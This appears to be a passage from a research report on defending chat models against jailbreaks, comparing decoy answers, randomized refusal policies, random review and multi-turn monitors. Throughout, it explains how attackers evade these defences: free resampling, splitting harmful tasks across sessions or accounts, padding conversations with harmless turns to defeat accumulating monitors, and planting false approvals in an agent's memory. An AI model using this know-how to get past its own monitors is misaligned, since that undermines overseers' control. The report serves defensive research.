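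Decoys help the defender less when the attacker can check them more easily. An attacker can often test computer code in minutes, while testing a chemical procedure may take a laboratory and several weeks. An attacker can also ask the same question in several sessions and compare the replies. Genuine answers should agree on the facts, but decoys that a model invents separately often won't. CoopGuard keeps its decoys consistent within a conversation, but doing so across accounts would require a shared record.

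Experience with honeypots, decoy computer systems that security teams set up to attract hackers, suggests that informed attackers can be hard to fool. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test in which an AI agent recognized honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions included specific clues, and 19% without them. A decoy answer offers different clues, but the gap shows how much an attacker can gain from knowing what to look for.

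A decoy must attract the attacker without being useful. *Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (2025) therefore scores decoys on how valuable they seem to attackers and on whether they give any user directly usable dangerous information. Real details make a decoy more convincing under inspection, but some of them may help the attacker.

### What decoys cost honest users

On a balanced set of benign and malicious requests, CoopGuard detected 98% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 9% of the benign ones. In the running example, it would flag 98 attackers and 891 benign users. Average scores for answers to ordinary questions also fell, from 8.43 to 7.82 on GPT-5 and from 9.31 to 7.71 on DeepSeek-V3. Each turn took 1.2 to 1.5 seconds, which Li, Liu and colleagues describe as a deliberate burden on attackers, though benign users have to wait too.

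Zhao and colleagues argue that ProAct does not reduce usefulness, because it acts only when the model has detected a malicious request. But models sometimes refuse harmless requests, and ProAct would replace those refusals with decoys. The user may then act on the decoy instead of looking elsewhere, as they would know to do after a refusal.

The running example gives a rough limit on how harmful such mistakes can be before decoys stop being worthwhile. The original monitor flags 80 attackers and 495 benign users. Suppose 40 of the flagged attackers would return after a plain refusal and succeed, and decoys would satisfy half of them. Decoys then prevent 20 jailbreaks, which saves 1,000 points. The limit is therefore about 3 points of harm from a false answer to each of the 495 benign users, compared with 1 point for a refusal. If the monitor caught just as many attackers but flagged only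 0.05% of benign users, the limit would rise to about 200 points. A false answer to the nurse's question about overdoses could still do more harm than that.

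## When does randomizing the defence help?

A defender can also keep attackers uncertain by randomizing its refusal policy, which doesn't require giving anyone a false answer. In the scrutiny game, mixing two kinds of scrutiny reduced the attacker's chance of success from 50% to 40%. How much a real defender gains depends mostly on how often attackers can retry and what they lose when an attempt fails.

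### The case for a mixture

The best-known argument for randomizing comes from research on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image with changes too small for a person to notice that make a classifier mislabel it. *Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) models these attacks as a zero-sum game. The defender chooses a classifier, and the attacker, who knows the choice, alters each image within a fixed limit. The attacker also incurs a small penalty for altering images, which represents a limited number of queries or the risk of detection.

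Pinot and colleagues prove that this game has no equilibrium if each side must choose a single strategy. The attacker is penalized for altering images, so its best attack alters only those close enough to the boundary between two labels to cross it. The defender's best response is to relabel the area where the altered images end up. But this creates a new boundary near other images, so the attacker does better to target those instead. The scrutiny game has the same kind of cycle.

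Their second theorem is that for any deterministic classifier, some mixture has a lower worst-case loss. The mixture uses the original classifier most of the time and otherwise a second one, which is the best response to the optimal attack on the first. In the paper's small example, 8 attacks succeed against the original classifier. Retraining it on those attacks prevents 5 but makes 4 new ones possible, so 7 succeed. Under an even mixture, 2 of the original attacks always work, and the other 6 work half the time, as do 3 new ones. On average, 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5 attacks succeed.

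The theorem applies only when the attacker is subject to the penalty and cannot randomize. The original classifier must also keep a weight above both λ and 1 − λ, where λ is the size of the penalty, between 0 and 1. The theorem doesn't establish how large the improvement is.

Pinot and colleagues tested a mixture on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Under attack, it labelled 55% of images correctly, compared with 42% for a single classifier trained on adversarial examples. However, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) found in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that the gain came from testing with an unsuitable attack. That attack tries to fool the average of the two classifiers, and an alteration designed to do this can fail to fool either one. Their attack takes the classifiers one at a time and keeps an alteration only if it does not make the mixture more accurate.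 Against this attack, the mixture did worse than the single classifier. The theorem still holds, but the experiment no longer shows that this way of building a mixture works.

### When a mixture is better than its parts

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) show in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* that a mixture of classifiers under attack is never worse than the average of its members. It is strictly better only if, for some images, the attacker can fool several members separately but cannot fool all of them with the same alteration. They call this a matching penny configuration, after a game in which one player hides a coin as heads or tails and the other guesses.

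The scrutiny game is similar, because a disguised message works best against one kind of scrutiny and a gradual conversation against the other. An attack that works equally well against both would remove the benefit of mixing.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also prove that for any randomized classifier with two labels, some deterministic classifier does at least as well. This is compatible with Pinot and colleagues' result because here the attacker faces no penalty and the deterministic classifier need not be one of the mixture's members. If the mixture picks one of several classifiers at random, the deterministic alternative is a weighted vote among all of them. With more than two labels, a weighted vote may not match the mixture. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) identifies three conditions necessary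 for randomization to help and constructs cases in which it greatly reduces the risk.

A filter that either blocks a message or lets it through has two labels, so a developer that can run all its filters on every message should probably combine their results instead of choosing one filter at random. Randomizing is more useful to a defender who cannot run everything, like the one in the scrutiny game.

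### What free retries do

These theorems concern the average error on a single attempt, but an attacker may be able to repeat an attempt without penalty. If the defender makes an independent draw for each attempt, the earlier retry formula, 1 − (1 − q)^n, gives the chance of at least one success. With q = 0.05, that chance is 64% after 20 tries and 92% after 50.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call the advantage an attacker gains by resubmitting the same input the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until their parents give in. If a classifier labels an altered image correctly with probability p on each fresh random draw, it labels all N identical submissions correctly with probability p^N. If the defender draws once and reuses that draw, the probability stays at p for any N.

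They tested this on randomized smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common label. Accuracy fell as the attacker resubmitted the same images if the noise was fresh each time, but stayed the same if the noise was fixed.

A defence with a fixed random draw could be easier to attack if the attacker knows the draw. Lucas and colleagues therefore also attacked fixed versions of three defences with full knowledge of how they worked. Two were about as robust as the random originals. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Its accuracy under attack fell from 88% to 67% when it always used the same noise. Alternating between two noise patterns raised accuracy to 83%, and using three matched the original. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from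 removing the noise rather than from the randomness. That seems right, but a loss of 21 points is a large exception to their general advice to avoid randomness.

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes another way to fix the randomness in advance. The defender makes several random draws, keeps them all and takes a majority vote. The number of draws needed grows with the logarithm of the number of possible attacks, so doubling the attacks adds only a fixed number of draws.

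### One account or many

With fresh randomization, the defender draws a new defence for every query. With persistent randomization, the defender draws once per account, or once per period for everybody, and keeps using that defence. Suppose an attacker has one message that works under 5% of the possible draws, and can send it 50 times. The table gives the chance of at least one success.

| When the defender draws | 50 tries from one account | One try from each of 50 accounts |
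|---|---|---|
| For every query | 92% | 92% |
| Once per account | 5% | 92% |
| Once per period, for everybody | 5% | 5% |

With one account and a persistent draw, a defender that refuses the message once will refuse it the other 49 times too. A fresh draw on each try gives the attacker another chance.

An attacker with many accounts gets a new draw with each one, so drawing once per account does not lower the chance of success over 50 accounts. But it makes each draw more expensive, because the attacker must pay for an account instead of a message. If a success is worth 100 points, a draw with a 5% chance of success is worth 5 points, so the attacker has no reason to continue when a new account costs more than that. Drawing once per period for everybody removes the advantage of having many accounts, but a message that works for one account then works for all of them until the next draw,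 and the attacker can share it.

If the attacker sends the message all 50 times, the expected number of successes is 2.5 in every cell of the table. A persistent draw only makes those successes occur together or not at all. It therefore helps most when the first success causes most of the harm, for example when an attacker needs to obtain a set of instructions only once.

Persistence also protects only against repetition. An attacker who sends 20 different messages from one account, each with an independent 5% chance under the draw, still has a 64% chance of success. The attacker may also learn the result of the draw. Suppose the defender in the scrutiny game draws once, scrutinizing messages with probability 1/4 and conversations with probability 3/4. An attacker who learns the result succeeds 70% of the time if the defender is scrutinizing messages and 50% if the defender is scrutinizing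 conversations, for an average of 55%. This is worse for the defender than a fresh draw (40%) or always scrutinizing conversations (50%).

As a compromise, the defender could tie the random draw to the content of the message, so that the same message gets the same decision whichever account sends it. The attacker then needs a new message for each draw. But the defender would have to recognize slightly reworded copies, or the attacker could get new draws with little effort.

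### Moving the target

In network security, defenders have tried to change the system before an attacker can exploit what they have learned about it. In *A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security*, Sengupta, Chowdhary and colleagues (2019) describe defences that keep switching between configurations of a system, for example by changing its software or open network ports. The switching has to be random, because an attacker with enough time could learn a regular schedule. However, switching can make the service slower or less reliable for ordinary users.

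Viswanathan, Bose and Paruchuri (2023), in *Learning Effective Strategies for Moving Target Defense with Switching Costs*, include such costs in a repeated game. A web application that can use either of two databases and either of two programming languages has up to four configurations. In each round, the defender chooses one and an attacker, who has seen the earlier choices, tries to exploit it. The defender's total payoff over T rounds is

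Σ [r_t − s(d_{t−1}, d_t)],

where d_t is the configuration in round t, s is the cost of switching to it from the previous one, and r_t is zero if the attack fails and negative if it succeeds.

The defender wants to learn from experience and do nearly as well, on average, as with the best single configuration. Viswanathan and colleagues cite a proof that no algorithm can guarantee this against attackers who use what they saw in earlier rounds, if the comparison accounts for how those attackers would have reacted to that configuration. The researchers' own algorithm estimates how well each configuration performs, adds random noise, subtracts the switching cost and picks the configuration with the highest result. It has no useful guarantee either, but in tests with data from the US National Vulnerability Database, it did about as well as earlier methods that need more information about the attackers.

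In the scrutiny game, a defender who draws afresh each round changes the kind of scrutiny in 3/8 of rounds. Mixing lowers the attack success rate by 10 percentage points, which adds 5 points per round to the defender's payoff if each jailbreak subtracts 50. Mixing is therefore worthwhile only if each switch subtracts less than about 13 points.

Drawing less often would save the defender money, but it would also give an attacker who discovers the current kind of scrutiny more time to exploit it. If the attacker discovers it after one round and the defender keeps each draw for ten, the attacker succeeds 53.5% of the time, compared with 50% against the best fixed choice. With these numbers, a defender who keeps each draw for more than three rounds should use the best fixed choice instead.

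A developer who switches a chatbot between defence configurations would have to test each one before using it. Users might also find that the model answers a question one day and refuses it the next.

### Random review with a penalty

Randomizing is clearly useful when the defender can review only some attempts and can punish the attackers it catches. Suppose an attacker gains G if nobody reviews the attempt and loses L if somebody does. If the defender reviews each attempt with probability r, the attacker expects

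(1 − r)G − rL.

The attacker's expected payoff is zero or less when r ≥ G/(G + L), so a rational attacker who knows r does not attack when r is above that threshold. With G = 100, the defender has to review only 10% of attempts if L = 900, half if L = 100, and all of them if the attacker loses nothing by being caught (L = 0).

Game theorists have studied this kind of problem since the 1960s. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of events, such as seismic signals under a nuclear test ban. Michael Maschler then extended the analysis to games that are not zero-sum and to inspectors who commit to a strategy in advance. Ferguson and Melolidakis's *On the Inspection Game* models a customs inspector and a smuggler.

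*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves a general version in which the other player can break the rules several times and can see each inspection. The game ends if the inspector catches a violation. If one inspection is left for n periods, the inspector should use it now with probability 1/(n + b), where b is the penalty divided by the reward for a successful violation. With ten periods and b = 1, the probability is 1/11 at first and rises to 1/3 when two periods are left. If the inspection is still unused in the last period, the inspector uses it then.

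The inspector does not need to know whether earlier violations succeeded, because the best schedule is the same either way. That would suit a developer, who may never find out about some jailbreaks. Von Stengel also shows that if the inspector commits to the random schedule, the other player obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain, but nothing deters them after the last one. A developer can avoid this problem more easily than an arms inspector, since attackers usually cannot see how many reviews are left.

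A small amount of review can prevent much more harm if it deters attackers. In the running example, 100 of 10,000 users are attackers, and the defender loses 5,000 points if it answers everybody. Suppose it reviews one session in ten before the user gets an answer, losing 0.2 points per review, or 200 points in total. If attackers lose nothing when caught, the reviews stop about 10 of them and save 500 points. If attackers lose slightly more than 900 points when caught, all 100 stay away and the reviews save 5,000 points.

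Each retry now gives the defender another chance to catch the attacker. If an attacker makes 20 attempts and the defender reviews each with probability 10%, the chance of catching the attacker at least once is 88%.

Reviewers will also make mistakes. If they wrongly close the accounts of 1% of the benign users they review, about 10 people lose their accounts. At 100 points each, these closures add 990 points, bringing the total to 1,190, which is still much less than 5,000.

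The threshold rises if reviews can miss an attack. If a review detects an attack with probability e, the defender has to review at least a fraction G/[e(G + L)] of attempts. With G = 100, L = 300 and e = 0.8, this is 31% instead of 25%. If e is below G/(G + L), even reviewing everything does not deter the attacker.

Random review deters less in offline monitoring, because the attacker already has the answer when the review takes place. The attacker then expects G − rL, so the review rate r must exceed G/L to deter them, which is impossible unless the penalty L is larger than the gain G. An anonymous attacker may lose only an account worth 5 points. If a success is worth 100, the defender would have to review about 95% of attempts before answering, and no amount of review afterwards would be enough. Random review is therefore more promising for customers with a verified identity or a valuable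 account than for people who can easily sign up again.

### Refusals that vary by accident

A language model's refusals are often random even when nobody intends them to be, because the model usually draws each next piece of text from a range of possibilities. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely next piece. The seed is the number that starts the random draws.

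In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models, using four temperatures and five seeds. A judge model classified each reply as a refusal, partial help or full help. The table gives the percentage of requests whose classification changed at least once.

| Model | Temperature 0, five seeds | Temperature 1, five seeds | All 20 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
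| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 18.4 | 27.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 22.8 | 26.3 |

Some classifications changed even at temperature zero, where the seed should make no difference. Larsen attributes this to small differences in hardware arithmetic and to inconsistency in the judge. Moving from a refusal to partial help also counts as a change, so a change doesn't necessarily mean that the model gave full help. The least stable requests mostly concerned copyrighted text, while requests about self-harm got very consistent replies.

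*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on 2,650 harmful and harmless prompts. When the models were given the prompts they had refused at temperature zero, they still refused 91.9% of the time on average at the unusually high temperature of 2. But when each model answered each prompt ten times, it gave at least one coherent answer that wasn't a refusal for 14.5% to 38.2% of those prompts, depending on the model. Not all of these answers were harmful, since the models had also refused some harmless prompts.

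If the other 8.1% of replies had all been coherent answers, spread evenly and independently over the prompts, ten tries would have produced at least one such answer for 57% of the prompts. The actual figures are lower, partly because some of the replies were incoherent and probably also because some prompts are much less stable than others. The retry formula can mislead when q is an average. Suppose an attempt works half the time on 10% of harmful requests and never on the rest. The average success rate is 5%, and the formula predicts that 20 tries will succeed on 64% of requests, but the attacker actually succeeds on only about 10%. The attacker can still do a lot of damage by concentrating on the unstable requests.

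The Best-of-N attack of 2024 exploited this weakness by sampling many attempts, and its success rate grew predictably with the number of attempts.

In a mixed strategy, the defender sets the odds so that the attacker gains nothing by switching methods. Accidental variation is not a mixed strategy in any useful sense, because nobody sets the odds of an accidental refusal. They depend on how uncertain the model is about a request, regardless of the attacker's other options. The outcome is also drawn again on each attempt, so the attacker can keep asking, and a failed attempt may carry no penalty. People who run an open model themselves can choose the temperature.

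Howard and colleagues' fix removes most of the randomness from the decision to refuse but keeps it in the wording of answers. The system begins a reply at temperature zero and returns it if it is a refusal. Otherwise, it discards the reply and samples an answer as usual. This raised the share of refusals that survived at temperature 2 from 91.9% to 98.3%, and typical response times for other prompts rose by only 2–4%. Mistaken refusals also become more consistent, so benign users are less likely to get an answer by asking again.

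### When should a defender randomize?

A random policy can do better than the best fixed one only if attackers respond to it. In the running example, suppose the defender refuses flagged requests with probability x and the attackers behave the same whatever x is. The total loss is 5,000 − 3,505x, which is lowest at x = 1, so randomizing only gives up some of the protection. Refusing requests at random, without using any evidence, is worse still. Refusing 10% of all requests adds 990 points of loss from needless refusals and prevents at most 500 points of harm, most of which attackers will still cause if they can try again.

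| Randomizing | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Helps | The defender cannot run every check, and different attacks work against different checks |
| Helps | The defender can review only some attempts, and attackers lose enough when it catches them |
| Does nothing | The same attack works equally well against every version of the defence |
| Harms | Attackers can repeat an attempt for free, and one success is enough |
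| Harms | The defender keeps a draw long enough for attackers to learn and exploit it |
| Harms | Switching costs more than the unpredictability saves |

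## When does remembering earlier turns help the defender?

A stateful defender can learn about who is asking from earlier turns, whereas randomizing only makes a defence harder to predict. In the scrutiny game, a record of past play was useless against a competent attacker because the defender already knew it faced one. A chatbot's defender doesn't know which users are malicious, so a record can improve its guess.

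In the running example, 1% of users are attackers, and refusing is better than answering only if the evidence has a likelihood ratio above 1.98. Suppose a weak warning sign, such as an odd change of subject, appears in 30% of attackers' turns and 20% of benign users' turns. One sign has a ratio of 1.5, which is too low to justify a refusal. Two signs in separate turns have a combined ratio of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, which is high enough. A memoryless defender judges each sign alone, so it should never refuse because of one.

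A turn without the sign is slight evidence of innocence, with a ratio of 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. If every user makes the real request after ten turns of background, the best rule is to refuse those who have shown the sign at least four times. That stops 35% of attackers and 12% of benign users, and lowers the total loss from 5,000 points to about 4,450. With twenty turns, the cutoff is seven signs and the loss is about 3,900. Refusing everyone who shows the sign in one particular turn would instead raise the loss to 5,480.

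Multiplying the ratios assumes that the signs appear independently for a given type of user, but they often won't. A chemistry teacher may use alarming words in every message for the same innocent reason, and then the tenth sign adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

An attacker can also avoid building up evidence by starting a new session, which resets the odds to 1 to 99 unless the defender links it to the old one. And if an attacker's turns look just like a benign user's, each has a ratio of 1, so the odds stay the same however long the conversation lasts.

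### The cumulative-sum test

Multiplying ratios is the same as adding their logarithms, and a plain sum lets a user build up credit. In the example, ten turns without the sign lower the ratio to 0.26, and the defender then needs five signs instead of two. An attacker could build up this credit by chatting harmlessly first. The cumulative-sum test (CUSUM), which E. S. Page published in 1954, prevents this by resetting the sum to zero whenever it would become negative. It is designed to detect a change in behaviour that may begin at any time.

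Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, apply it to conversations. At each turn, a small network reads the chat model's internal activations and produces a risk score r_t between 0 and 1. The system converts the score to log-odds, Λ_t = log[r_t/(1 − r_t)], and updates the sum:

G_t = max(0, G_{t−1} + Λ_t − κ), with G_0 = 0.

Here κ is the average log-odds in benign conversations. The system raises an alarm when G_t reaches a threshold A. The following run uses invented scores, with κ = −2.2 (a risk score of about 0.10) and A = 3.

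| Turn | Risk score | Λ_t − κ | G_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | −0.74 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 1.35 | 1.82 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 1.58 | 3.40 |

The alarm goes off on the fourth turn, although no single score is above 0.35. A benign user who scored 0.40 on one turn and 0.05 on all others would reach 1.80 and return to zero three turns later.

Attackers can also use that forgiveness. In this example, about two and a half harmless turns cancel one turn at 0.40, so an attacker who knows the rule can continue indefinitely at less than a third of the original speed. If κ is exactly the benign average, benign users' evidence cancels out only on average, and in a long enough conversation chance alone will push the sum over any threshold. A developer expecting long conversations should set κ somewhat above that average.

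On three collections of multi-turn attacks, SafeDream raised its alarm an average of 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model gave a harmful answer. Five filters that judged each turn on its own raised their alarms, on average, only after the harmful answer. SafeDream also raised false alarms in 6.6% to 8.0% of benign conversations.

CUSUM reduced false alarms but did not make alarms earlier. When Yan, Lin and colleagues removed it, false alarms on their main collection rose from 7.9% to 13.8%, but the average lead also rose from 1.11 turns to 1.49, and the share of attacks detected from 88.7% to 93.8%. With the running example's penalties, and if every alarm came in time, the loss would be about 1,350 points with CUSUM and 1,680 without it. Waiting for more evidence is worthwhile here because it spares benign users false alarms. The early warning comes mostly from another component, which simulates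 possible continuations of the conversation when CUSUM's running sum is high but still below the threshold.

The order of the turns mattered. Shuffling them reduced the detector's AUROC from 0.908 to 0.633. AUROC measures how well the detector separates attacks from benign conversations, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. All these results come from one chat model, Qwen2.5-7B. The method needs access to a model's activations, and no attacker tried to evade SafeDream itself.

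### Why an average is not enough

If a developer averages the risk scores over a conversation, the result can never exceed the highest single score, as Corll (2026) points out in *Peak + Accumulation*. If every turn scores 0.5 and the threshold is 0.7, the average stays at 0.5 after twenty suspicious turns, still below the threshold.

Corll's alternative is meant for proxies, programs that check requests on their way to a model and have no time to consult another one. The proxy searches each turn for suspicious phrases in several categories and computes

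score = highest turn score + 0.45 × share of turns with a match + 0.15 × (number of categories − 1),

with bonuses for steadily rising scores and for near repetition. It caps the result at 1 and blocks the request at 0.7. Four turns that each score 0.5 in the same category now give 0.95. One match worth 0.3 in the last of four turns gives 0.41.

The formula caught 534 of 588 attacks (90.8%) and wrongly flagged 121 of 10,066 benign conversations (1.20%). In the running example, those rates would reduce the loss to about 580 points. But Corll assembled nearly all the attacks from existing jailbreak sentences that fell into the detector's categories, so the high recall is unsurprising. The formula caught no attacks in two other collections, where the attackers used innocuous language. Corll treats such attacks as out of scope for phrase matching. The loss against them in the running example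 would be about 5,120 points, slightly more than with no defence.

Because the formula uses the share of matching turns, harmless turns can still lower the score, as they would in an average. Four turns at 0.5 give a score of 0.95 in a four-turn conversation, but only 0.68 if the conversation also has six harmless turns. Of the 54 attacks the formula missed, 15 opened with benign turns.

A trained detector can learn its own way of combining turns. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes one that summarizes each turn and then compares the summaries. It found 92.1% of the jailbreaks in a test set of 14,038 conversations, and 95.9% of the conversations it flagged were jailbreaks. It did significantly worse when the comparison was replaced with a simple average. The detector considers only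 the last 24 turns, so it misses earlier evidence.

### When there is nothing to add up

CUSUM did much worse in *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), an audit published in August 2026. The audit ran 6,000 conversations on six open models, with each harmful goal split over four turns. The attacks succeeded in 2,526 conversations, and the CUSUM monitor raised an alarm in only 306 of those (12.1%). It raised an alarm in 523 of the other 3,474 (15.1%), so an alarm was slightly less likely when a jailbreak succeeded than when it didn't. The unsuccessful conversations seem to have been failed attacks rather than ordinary use, so the 15.1% does not measure over-refusal.

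CUSUM is mathematically guaranteed to have the shortest possible worst-case delay in detecting a change for a given rate of false alarms. The guarantee requires the evidence added at each turn to be negative on average in benign conversations and positive on average once an attack begins. Pratap and colleagues call this the drift premise, and it failed in their test. When each step of an attack is polite and harmless, a scorer that assesses individual turns scores it like a benign turn. The sum then has no tendency to rise, so CUSUM has no change to detect.

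This result is better evidence about the scores than about CUSUM. The audit set out to test a published monitor that had achieved a 93% success rate on its developers' own benchmark. The monitor's description does not specify how to accumulate evidence, so the auditors added CUSUM themselves. They used a keyword scorer for half of the conversations and a language model for the other half, and the published totals do not separate the two. SafeDream's network, by contrast, was trained on multi-turn attacks and computes each score from the whole conversation so far, which may explain much of the difference. The audit also doesn't measure the worst case, because its attackers did not adapt to the monitor.

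Some questions are evidence of an attack only in combination. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of attackers and 10% of benign users ask question A, and the same shares ask question B. Each question alone has a likelihood ratio of 1, so scoring the questions separately and adding the results cannot distinguish attackers from benign users. But if benign users choose the questions independently, only 1% of them ask both, and if attackers who ask one always ask the other, 10% of attackers ask both. The pair then has a likelihood ratio of 10. In the running example, refusing users who ask both would stop 10 attackers and 99 benign users, for a net saving of 401 points.

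Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define a class of failures that a defender can catch only by remembering earlier turns. In these failures, the session as a whole violates a policy, no turn reaches the threshold when judged alone, and some score based on the history does reach a threshold. The last condition matters because remembering earlier turns doesn't help if an attacker's whole conversation is indistinguishable from a student's.

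Tests of whether a detector uses earlier turns are easy to get wrong. In CoSafe, an older collection, every gradual attack has three user turns and every comparison conversation has one, so a program that only counts turns separates them perfectly. Mishra and colleagues instead paired attacks with benign conversations of the same length and topic. Their detector, trained only on synthetic conversations, reached an AUROC of 0.919 on human-written attacks and benign conversations of equal length.

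### When the session ends

A defender who reads whole conversations still has no memory of earlier ones when the user opens a new one. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) measured how much this helps attackers. They divided two harmful projects, a phishing kit and a firebomb, into parts and presented the parts to nine models in three ways. They counted an attempt as successful if the combined results covered at least half of a checklist for the project.

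| How the attacker presents the parts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| All in one message | 18.7% |
| One at a time in one conversation | 26% |
| Each in a separate session | 37.4% |

The share of failures due to refusals also fell from each row to the next. But splitting the task made no meaningful difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4.

A defender that carries a summary of each user's history from session to session may lose a harmless-looking fragment that matters later, because nobody knows in advance which fragments will matter. In Isak and Dressman's tests, a detector based on such summaries became less accurate when the history contained many benign sessions and when an attacker filled it with duplicates. Their system, Magnet, instead keeps a checklist for each user. Experts list the components of each kind of attack in advance, and the system ticks off a component when the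 user obtains it. Harmless sessions cannot remove a tick. The system flags a user who has collected a set share of the components for any one attack.

A checklist whose entries never expire will eventually flag many benign heavy users, as a calculation made for this report shows. Suppose an attack has four components, each of which appears in 1% of a benign user's sessions, and the defender flags anyone who has shown at least three. The defender will have flagged 0.3% of benign users after 10 sessions and 53% after 100. It therefore has to let old entries expire, and a patient attacker can wait until they do.

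Memory across sessions also depends on knowing that the sessions belong to the same person. Isak and Dressman assume that the attacker stays with one account. An attacker who opens a new account for each component starts with an empty checklist every time, so the strength of the protection depends on how hard it is to open new accounts. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) considers attackers who have a weaker model without safeguards as well as the stronger, monitored one. They can give the easy parts to the weaker model, which leaves the defender fewer turns to examine. Even so, the paper reports that defences that track a user's queries showed promise, while detectors that examine single prompts struggled.

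### When both sides remember

In the usual setup, only the attacker remembers earlier turns. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measures how much memory helps each side. Of the 21 scenarios in its benchmark, eleven concern indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model is processing for someone else, and six concern leaks of private data. The results therefore apply to jailbreaking only by analogy.

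Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender. Each pairing played five battles per scenario, for a total of 945. A battle lasted up to 15 rounds and ended at the first successful attack. The attacker saw its earlier attempts, the replies and feedback from the scoring program, while the defender started a fresh session every round.

| Defender | Success in the first round | Success within 15 rounds |
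|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The success rate was still rising at the fifteenth round, so a larger query budget would probably have raised it further.

More attempts alone do not explain the rise. In a separate test on three scenarios, attackers who could see their history won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers who could not see it won none of 36 with the same 15 attempts per battle. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender had approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but 11 wins to none is still a large difference. Since the attackers without history fought only 36 battles, their true win rate could be as high as about 10%.

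Jain and colleagues then gave the defender a memory of the earlier rounds. They also varied whether the attacker's instructions described a defender that forgets or one that remembers. Each cell in the next table covers 54 battles, with Opus as the attacker.

| Attacker's instructions describe | Defender forgets | Defender remembers |
|---|---|---|
| A defender that forgets | 57.4% | 31.5% |
| A defender that remembers | 3.7% | 14.8% |

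With the first set of instructions, memory cut the attack success rate from 57.4% to 31.5%. With the second set, the attacker did better against a defender that remembered, winning 8 times rather than 2, but this difference could be chance. If we treat the table as a zero-sum game, the attacker should use the first set, which works better against either defender, and the defender's best response is to remember. The value of the game is therefore 31.5%. The attacker's attempt to allow for the defender's memory backfired, although better instructions might have worked.

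Nearly all of the benefit came from one of the three scenarios, in which the defender had to list tasks from a meeting transcript without including an account number that the attacker had planted. Memory reduced the attacker's wins there from 13 of 18 to 1. Wins fell only from 13 to 11 in a scenario about a secret password and stayed at 5 in one about a forged update to a paper's review scores. Perhaps the defender can easily recognize repeated attempts to plant the same account number, whereas each request that draws out the password looks like a new programming question. Six battles for each model and condition are too few to tell whether this explanation is right.

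A fixed instruction, which requires no memory, helped in a different scenario. When Jain and colleagues told defenders to distrust later additions that contradict the original material, attacker wins in the forged-review scenario fell from 13 of 45 to none, but wins in the password scenario stayed at 18 of 45. A defender may need both memory and the instruction, though neither did much in the password scenario.

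Forgetting also leaves a model open to repeats of the same attack. The researchers replayed 62 successful sequences of messages in fresh sessions. The sequences worked in 67% of trials against the model they had originally jailbroken and in 12% of trials against the other two models.

### When memory helps the attacker

A chat model's memory is the conversation itself, and the attacker writes half of it. *THRD* (2026), which describes a defence against multi-turn jailbreaks, argues that earlier turns, including the model's own replies, build up momentum that makes harmful compliance more likely. Mishra and colleagues use the term context poisoning for a related problem, in which a user inserts text resembling a policy early in the conversation and the model later treats it as established. More context can therefore make the model easier to steer, though it can also make the attack easier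 for a monitor to detect.

A developer can separate the two by giving the monitor its own record. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* for agents, which are models that act through tools such as email and file storage. Before each action, their system, ShadowMem, updates a short safety record, which a judge uses to approve or reject the action. The test attacks chained tool calls that look harmless one at a time, such as finding a confidential file, looking up an outside contact and sending an email. ShadowMem reduced the attacks' success rate from 100% to 8.3%, while the agent still completed 94.4% of benign tasks.

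The short record also worked better than the full one. A judge that had received the same kind of training but reread the whole history let 16.7% of attacks through and allowed only 77.8% of benign tasks. The short record was useless without training, because an untrained judge that used it stopped every attack only by rejecting everything.

Wang and colleagues also attacked the memory itself. Attackers who knew how the system worked inserted false notes, for example that the security team had approved the action.

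| Attack | Untrained memory | Trained memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool chain | 0% | 8.3% |
| Aimed at the memory | 25.0% | 8.3% |
| Aimed at the judge | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Aimed at both | 37.5% | 12.5% |

The untrained system copied the false approvals into its record and began to allow harmful actions, while the trained system recorded them as warning signs. All these rates are multiples of 1/24, which suggests only 24 test attacks. The change from 8.3% to 12.5% would then reflect a single attack.

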